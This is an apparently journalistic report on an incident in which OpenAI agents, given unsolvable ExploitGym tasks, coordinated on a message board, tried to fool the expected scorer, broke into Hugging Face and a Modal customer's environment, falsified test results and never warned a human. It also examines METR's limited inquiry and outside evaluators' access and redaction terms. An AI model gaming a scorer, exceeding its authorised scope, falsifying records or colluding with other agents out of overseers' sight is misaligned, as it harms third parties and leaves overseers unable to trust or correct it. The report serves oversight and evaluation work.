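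The trouble began with unsolvable tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the weakness the task specifies. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one posted a request for help, which others soon answered. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and by early on 12 July they had reached private databases and code. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

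The agents also took over a computing environment that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base, so the attack had at least one victim besides Hugging Face. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

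The two sides reached an agreement on 29 July, the day after METR published its list of questions for such investigations. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The summary, which has the same title as the full report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the investigators could study.

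The agreement limited them to seven questions, listed here with their answers in brief.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified weakness |
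| What did they do, and in what order? | Set up a message board, looked for ways to cheat, then attacked Hugging Face |
| How did they reason? | Most wanted information about how OpenAI would score them, and many recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on projects that probably no single agent could have completed |
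| Did ExploitGym contribute? | Yes, because its impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI asked the investigators to include the question about ExploitGym. It had an interest in the answer, since a faulty benchmark takes some of the blame off its models. But the answer is useful to anyone who runs such tests. The investigators also found that the instructions had clearly ruled out other methods.

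Under its usual policy, METR accepted nothing from OpenAI except free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's cyber filters interfered with this work until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

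The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for any data they wanted. They also couldn't run the internal research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't question the model or replay its decisions, which Anthropic had done with Claude Mythos 5.

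### Why two days weren't enough

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, but the full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

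OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. This time they tested the data by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

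For the visit on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main board. These brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced all but one to an agent in the enlarged set. If the set had covered only 95% of the activity, a random sample of 100 would have had at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time. The investigators' estimate that the set covered well over 95% is therefore reasonable, if their AI tools matched the messages to agents correctly.

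The larger set changed the findings and also made them more certain. The investigators learned only on the August 15 visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records. They could also trace messages from sender to reader, and so work out how the agents' big group projects had developed. If the inquiry had ended on July 31 as planned, it would have missed this.

On 3 August, OpenAI had turned down a request for broader data, saying it would take substantial extra time to assemble. The investigators had offered to continue without it as long as they could describe the gaps. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI supplied most of what they wanted. Their test had shown how much was missing, which probably made the request harder to put off.

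### What the agents wanted

According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents focused more on how the benchmark was scored.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag through the specified weakness. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

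The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, while 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The percentages also depend on the agents' chain of thought, a kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic about its own models in July. In this case, the agents' behaviour supports what they wrote. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into projects to fool the scorer.

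Removing benchmark solutions from Hugging Face therefore wouldn't have stopped agents that were looking for the scorer's code. Telling them exactly how the scorer worked might have removed their reason to look for it, but would also have made cheating easier.

### How the agents behaved

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged the same problem but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had explained away the evidence that its targets were real.

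A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent accepted the veto.

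None of the agents warned a human. The investigators searched all roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but every one dropped the idea. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A developer could give its agents a reporting channel, but that wouldn't help with an agent that saw no reason to use it.

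Some agents also ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat. Agents with more time left recruited ones that had nearly used up their allowance, and sometimes pressured them to go through with the experiments. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain some of this behavior, but the terms of the inquiry didn't allow the investigators to find out.

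### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly, so the investigators read selected passages and followed up the claims that seemed most important.

The investigators caught several mistakes by the analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure for an early draft, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no team of three could have read the material in six days.

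GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent reported this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the first report might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

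Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught the model lying in its analysis, but they say they can't rule out that it lied without their noticing. A model from another developer could have provided a partial check on a sample of the transcripts. The report doesn't make clear whether the terms allowed this.

Relying on AI weakens some findings more than others. People can check a few clear examples to confirm that Hugging Face was attacked and that agents exchanged messages. A claim that something hardly ever happened, such as an agent trying to deceive humans, is much less reliable because it depends on the AI recognising every case. Some searches also covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, including the one that checked whether agents understood that they were exceeding their task.

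### Falsified records

Agents falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples were small tests and were easy to spot once the investigators knew what to look for. The agents that explained themselves were trying to fool the scorer they expected, rather than human investigators, but anyone reading the transcript later would get the same false information.

An earlier search for deception had missed these cases, and the later search that found them also missed at least one agent known to have falsified results, so the true number is probably higher. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none. They note that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript, but if agents were forging results that well, they would have expected to see some moderately subtle attempts too.

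The record of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it, so they could have changed or deleted messages first. The investigators think tampering is unlikely, because the attempts they saw had all failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the investigators had no transcripts from the days when agents had the most control.

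The inquiry differed in this respect from the investigation of Anthropic's incidents, where nobody reported that a model had tampered with the evidence. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. If agents can alter the records, an outside investigator with complete access to them may still reach the wrong conclusion.

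The transcripts also didn't include a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when agents happened to check a clock. Where they could test these estimates, half were within about 12 seconds of the true time. Estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript could be off by hours, so it's somewhat uncertain which agent discovered a technique first.

### What the inquiry left out

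In an August talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The inquiry's terms did not cover either subject. They also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs.

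The investigators also couldn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers did tell them that the models had a general tendency to set up improvised message boards.

OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI paused some evaluations, fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July. It approved new experiments the next day, and by 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. The investigators could describe these events but had no mandate to assess the decision to restart.

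The switch also erased the messages on the old board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July.

The investigators also couldn't establish why the attack lost most of its agents. A large share stopped at the same time, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but they don't know what. Knowing whether an employee stopped the agents would help show how soon OpenAI noticed that something was wrong.

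OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report drew partly on their work, but they hadn't seen it beforehand and had no mandate to confirm it. Their report therefore doesn't endorse OpenAI's account of the parts they didn't cover.

Outsiders later examined one of these subjects. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and had found new vulnerabilities. That work helps to assess OpenAI's current monitoring, but it doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents in July.

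### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics have argued that an inquiry on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, excluded questions about the origins of the behaviour, and could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. Its staff also commented on the draft's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes in response.

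OpenAI could also have refused to let the investigators return, or could decline to invite them next time. The critics point out that air accident investigators don't depend on the airline's goodwill, and some want the law to require similar access to AI developers. A few think METR should have withdrawn when it became clear that the agents had begun to coordinate before the period METR had good data on. Withdrawing would have drawn attention to the restriction, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account.

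A harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, say they were conscious of this and that it affected some of their judgments during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' defence is that OpenAI extended their access twice and that they published the limits of their work. Each extension followed a draft that criticised the data as incomplete, and the second extension largely fixed the problem. Their report opens by stating that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal research model.

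This is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI steered the investigators away from evidence within the agreed period. OpenAI's own test, after all, showed that its first selection of transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. But an extension of time doesn't add questions, and the statement about redactions covers only the conclusions the investigators were allowed to reach. They were largely independent in answering the seven questions, but not in choosing them.

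The inquiry was also more of a joint effort than its title suggests. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators check 18.8 million other entries in the software store for hidden messages, and OpenAI staff explained how they had assembled the data. The investigators couldn't have done this alone in the time they had. This help made their findings more accurate, but OpenAI also controlled the terms of the inquiry, which kept some of the most important subjects out of the report.

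### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate the four incidents in the environments Irregular had built. The terms it described are broader than OpenAI's in several ways.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, with extension by mutual agreement |
| Transcripts | Almost all from the week of the attack | Includes transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents |
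| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | Not stated in the announcement |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Not stated in the announcement |

The difference in time is smaller than it looks, because the investigators worked on their OpenAI report between visits, and four weeks passed between the agreement and publication. But they could use the transcripts and question staff only while on site, and some questions came up after they had left.

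Access to transcripts from other periods could make more difference. It should let METR investigate whether the four incidents are part of a wider pattern, which OpenAI's terms did not allow it to do. Permission to share confidential information also matters, because employees have good reason to say little if answering a question might break a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's incidents should be easier to study in one respect: people can read much of the evidence themselves, because the incidents involved seven runs, each with a single model working alone. METR would still need AI to search for similar behaviour across many other transcripts. It will also examine the January incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had assessed only briefly.

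Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. But the agreement requires both sides to consent to an extension, so METR depends on Anthropic keeping to that intention. Anthropic's announcement also leaves open whether METR can run the models involved, including the internal research model. If it can't, METR would have to rely on Anthropic's replays to judge what the models might have done differently.

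If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. As of 23 November 2026, METR listed no report on the four incidents among its published updates, although it had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the agreement. Neither METR nor Anthropic has announced a publication date, and METR may have extended the work or may still be drafting the report. Anthropic has given the only detailed explanation so far of why its models attacked the organisations in those incidents.

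## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

The contract between a developer and an outside evaluator affects both what the evaluator can find and how much of it the public can read. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from contracts it had used for pre-release testing. These contracts required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing their work. Evaluators also had to keep their results, the outputs of any unreleased model, and the contract terms confidential.

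In one excerpt, a model counted as non-public if OpenAI hadn't released it by the date the evaluator wanted to publish. An evaluator that found a problem in a new model could expect fewer restrictions after its release, but if OpenAI kept the model for its own use, the results could stay confidential for years. Terms like these would restrict publication most for the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

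After that attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The two companies announced their terms in October and November.

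### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

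An outside evaluator at the lowest of three tiers investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle tier, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of the report, but the evaluator may challenge those redactions in public. METR is at the highest tier, with access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those at the middle tier.

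Anthropic therefore can't veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and safety practices. It can remove only certain kinds of information. CNA says these include customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. NDTV says METR can't see information in much the same categories. If so, Anthropic will seldom need to redact that information, and the important question is what else it may remove.

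After an incident, a developer's lawyers may well take part in its internal inquiry. Legal privilege might then prevent METR from seeing or publishing some of the company's earliest assessments of what went wrong.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it published a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has some reason to insist on approving this review, because a careless detail could help someone make a weapon. But the right to approve it would also let Anthropic hold back a critical review that contained no such detail. Anthropic has also said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards, so SecureBio is reviewing the work of a company that will soon decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

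Letting a developer approve reviews before publication can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose a developer commissions 20 reviews, and 10 of them find a serious problem. If the developer blocks five of those 10, two-thirds of the published reviews will be favourable, even though only half of the original 20 were.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with a developer's documents. Anthropic also chose METR itself, whereas a regulator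 chooses a bank's examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which has its own subject.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't encourage such subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

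Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but that it will also publish some of what it learns.

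This is considerably more than evaluators used to get. In 2025, OpenAI by default gave them models that it intended to release, with deeper access where an evaluation needed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs the model. An evaluator can't judge those procedures by sending prompts to a finished product.

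Apollo's agreement with OpenAI did give it access to earlier stages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code and data and the results of training runs, including the rewards and available reasoning, and can question intermediate versions of the models. Apollo could use this material to check whether a model learned to hide its mistakes because training rewarded it for doing so.

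### Who may talk to whom

Critics of the OpenAI agreements have focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

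An employee worried about a safety failure therefore has no private way to raise it with Apollo. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Evaluators can ask for a document only if they have some idea it exists, and employees are the people most likely to tell them.

Internal messages are useful because they record what people thought before they knew that an outsider would ask. In the incidents at Irregular, for example, messages from before the tests might have shown what staff at each company believed about the internet connection. Interviews held months later are less reliable, because people's memories tend to adjust to what they have since learned.

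Even with permission, employees may be reluctant to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the company ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, its remaining staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

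OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing important safety claims.

This is a reasonable defence of the access OpenAI gives on agreed subjects, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce has seen the contract and has no obvious reason to understate its access.

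### Who chooses the questions

A narrow question can lead to an accurate report that misses the main danger. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of the ways in which a developer's models misbehave, and according to thezvi it asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run. In a footnote, it acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, as Mother Jones points out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

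Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, so it can follow up unexpected findings without renegotiating the contract. But the first phase of its work probably wouldn't reveal misbehavior that occurred only in a smaller training run or in a contractor's test environment. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

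Apollo's access is similarly limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of question. For example, the agreed dates for the Hugging Face inquiry left out later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

thezvi thinks an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but none of the four agreements covers this. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover safety practices. An evaluator that studies only models might report that a monitor works well without learning that staff often ignore its warnings.

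On 22 September, before it signed these agreements, OpenAI named four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A developer has good reasons to suggest subjects, since it knows which decisions it has to make and where its own staff feel least certain, but it also knows which subjects would embarrass it and could leave them out.

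A narrow scope is sometimes the most useful. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's retraining experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations counted as relevant, and METR called the scope "intentionally narrow." Its 17 recommendations went to the researchers and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in time to influence the final procedure. A wider review might have told the public more, but OpenAI might not have been able to act on it before releasing the model.

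### Payment, future work and time

Transluce, like METR, is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. METR says on its website that its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports. Readers can then take those conflicts into account, although disclosure doesn't remove them.

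Goodfire's position looks closer to a contractor's, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. According to thezvi, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm whose assessor role could lead to a sale worth billions has much more at stake than an ordinary fee.

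An unpaid evaluator may also want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. The two organizations haven't agreed on the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's consent for the second assessment. This gives Transluce a reason to be tactful, although it has said it will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

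OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks for anyone who will see unreleased models. They could also give a developer a respectable reason to exclude a researcher it considered hostile, and the public probably wouldn't hear about the exclusion unless the evaluator objected.

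A short assessment can find a serious gap in a monitor, but it gives less assurance that there are no others. Any delay reduces that assurance further. During the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI took 12 days to supply data it had first declined to provide. A similar delay would take more than a quarter of Transluce's six weeks.

### Approval, redaction and the right to disclose it

By 2026, evaluators generally negotiated over the evidence in a report instead of needing approval for the whole report. In May, METR published a report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's announcement, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they had no editorial control.

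An evaluator with confidential access can still publish an unfavourable verdict. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument using non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions if it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The same rule applies when OpenAI decides what to let Apollo see. But most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model are also confidential. If OpenAI removed one, Apollo would have to prove that confidentiality wasn't the real reason, which would be hard.

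Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms that the information is correct. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, but Apollo can't find any record of this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish the engineer's claim, but it can say that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

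This rule can be defended because the engineer may have misremembered, and repeating the mistake in a report would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for Apollo. But the rule also lets OpenAI confirm or withhold evidence about its own conduct. An outside investigator would normally want to decide for itself whether to believe a witness.

Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. If it tested four models and found serious deception only in the internal one, its public report on the other three could be accurate and still mislead readers about OpenAI's models. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those it can't publish, to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

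OpenAI's September principles also include time to fix problems before publication. Software companies commonly ask for this when a researcher finds a security flaw, because an early announcement could help attackers. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that a model is deceptive, since nobody may know how to fix it. An evaluator would need a firm deadline so that publication of such a finding isn't postponed indefinitely.

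Evaluators' freedom to disclose redactions matters almost as much as the redactions themselves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency", an evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, as essential. If readers know that a developer removed the main evidence for a reassuring conclusion, they can give the conclusion less weight. Without that right, readers might be unable to tell whether the developer removed nothing from a summary or removed the worst finding.

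### Two redacted reports

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the vulnerabilities they found. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

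OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private. A precise description of a monitor's blind spots would help anyone who wanted an agent to avoid detection, at least until the company had fixed them. But this doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't disclose that OpenAI had redacted anything. Reporting that it had removed two passages about unfixed flaws, for example, wouldn't have helped anyone find those flaws.

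The evaluators published the summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI told them it had by then repaired all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't checked the repairs, so readers have independent evidence of the flaws but not of the repairs. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

METR had more freedom to describe the redactions in its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. It spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff, then submitted a report of around 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this and added that the public had to rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal".

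The main conclusion was still published. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and guessed that much of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company with a veto might have wanted to remove that statement.

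The redactions weakened the report's support for its explanation. Outsiders can't see how METR divided the acceleration among computing power, data and better methods, so they can't check whether another reasonable analyst would have reached the same view. This matters because METR was unsure of some of its findings. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic down within a year, but said its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed something.

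Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The second reason appeals to the public's safety instead of the company's profits. It is plausible, because if a particular use of AI doubled the speed of research, rivals would want to copy it. But the public would need the same information to judge the risk. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped competitors without reading it. An independent reader with access to the full report could check this, provided that Anthropic didn't choose the reader.

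It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors might have welcomed evidence that its research was accelerating. But its chief executive had been calling for the industry to slow down, which made the same evidence awkward.

McCandlish said that this work had begun well before METR's embedded access and was separate from it. The November redactions therefore don't show how Anthropic will apply its October terms. If Anthropic can redact only customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, much of the evidence about research speed should remain in future reports. If it can also redact research methods, METR could again have to publish conclusions without most of the evidence for them.

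### Protecting the developer's secrets

AI companies worry that an outside evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to a rival, according to The Straits Times. The concern is stronger with the evaluator METR because it assesses several competitors, and a careless employee or a break-in there could expose the secrets of more than one of them. In February 2026, METR published an account of how it protects confidential information.

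Developers reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI's November protocols provide for a secure workspace, disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

These precautions can also make an investigation less thorough. Employees may speak less freely if a colleague is escorting the visitor. An evaluator that can't take its notes away may be unable to check a claim while writing, as happened in the Hugging Face inquiry. Working only on the developer's equipment may keep an evaluator from using software it knows and trusts. Transluce has negotiated permission to use some of its own tools and tests, which should help it avoid depending entirely on OpenAI's methods.

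An evaluator with good security has a stronger argument for wider access, because the developer can less easily justify a restriction by citing the risk of a leak. But security doesn't settle disputes over publication, since even a perfectly secure evaluator wants to publish some of what it has learned, and the developer may regard that information as a trade secret.

The main terms compare as follows. A dash marks a term that the accounts discussed here don't cover.

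| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | SecureBio at Anthropic, lowest tier | METR at Anthropic, highest tier | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring of OpenAI's agents | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
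| Models and documents | Internal code and documentation | Narrower than METR's | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, intermediate versions, code and training data | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff | Some technical staff | – | Encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Only those OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
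| Payment | None to METR | – | None | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Time | Three weeks | – | – | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | Broad summary only | Needs Anthropic's approval | Needs no approval | Two public reports | Public report under Transluce's editorial control |
| What the developer can keep out | Sensitive information | Anything, by refusing approval | Narrow categories, including customer data and privileged information | Confidential information, and staff statements without an attestation | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
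| Right to disclose redactions | No | – | Yes, and to dispute them publicly | Yes, and to explain their effect | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |

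## Changes to test environments, contracts and law since the incidents

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026. By 31 August it had restarted them, including those run by outside partners, under new rules. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber filters to commit to these rules, and says it follows them in its own tests.

In October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

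### Which control would have stopped what

The incidents at Irregular and UK AISI had several causes, and each control removes a different one.

| Control | What it would have changed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every route to the internet before a run | Irregular and its clients would have known that the environments were online | UK AISI's test, where access was deliberate |
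| Block outbound traffic by default | Models couldn't have used a route that nobody knew about | Flaws in the software that does the blocking |
| State the scope in the prompt | Models would have had less reason to treat outside systems as targets | Claude Mythos 5, which left a stated scope at UK AISI |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models would have had less reason to look elsewhere | A target that fails partway through a run |
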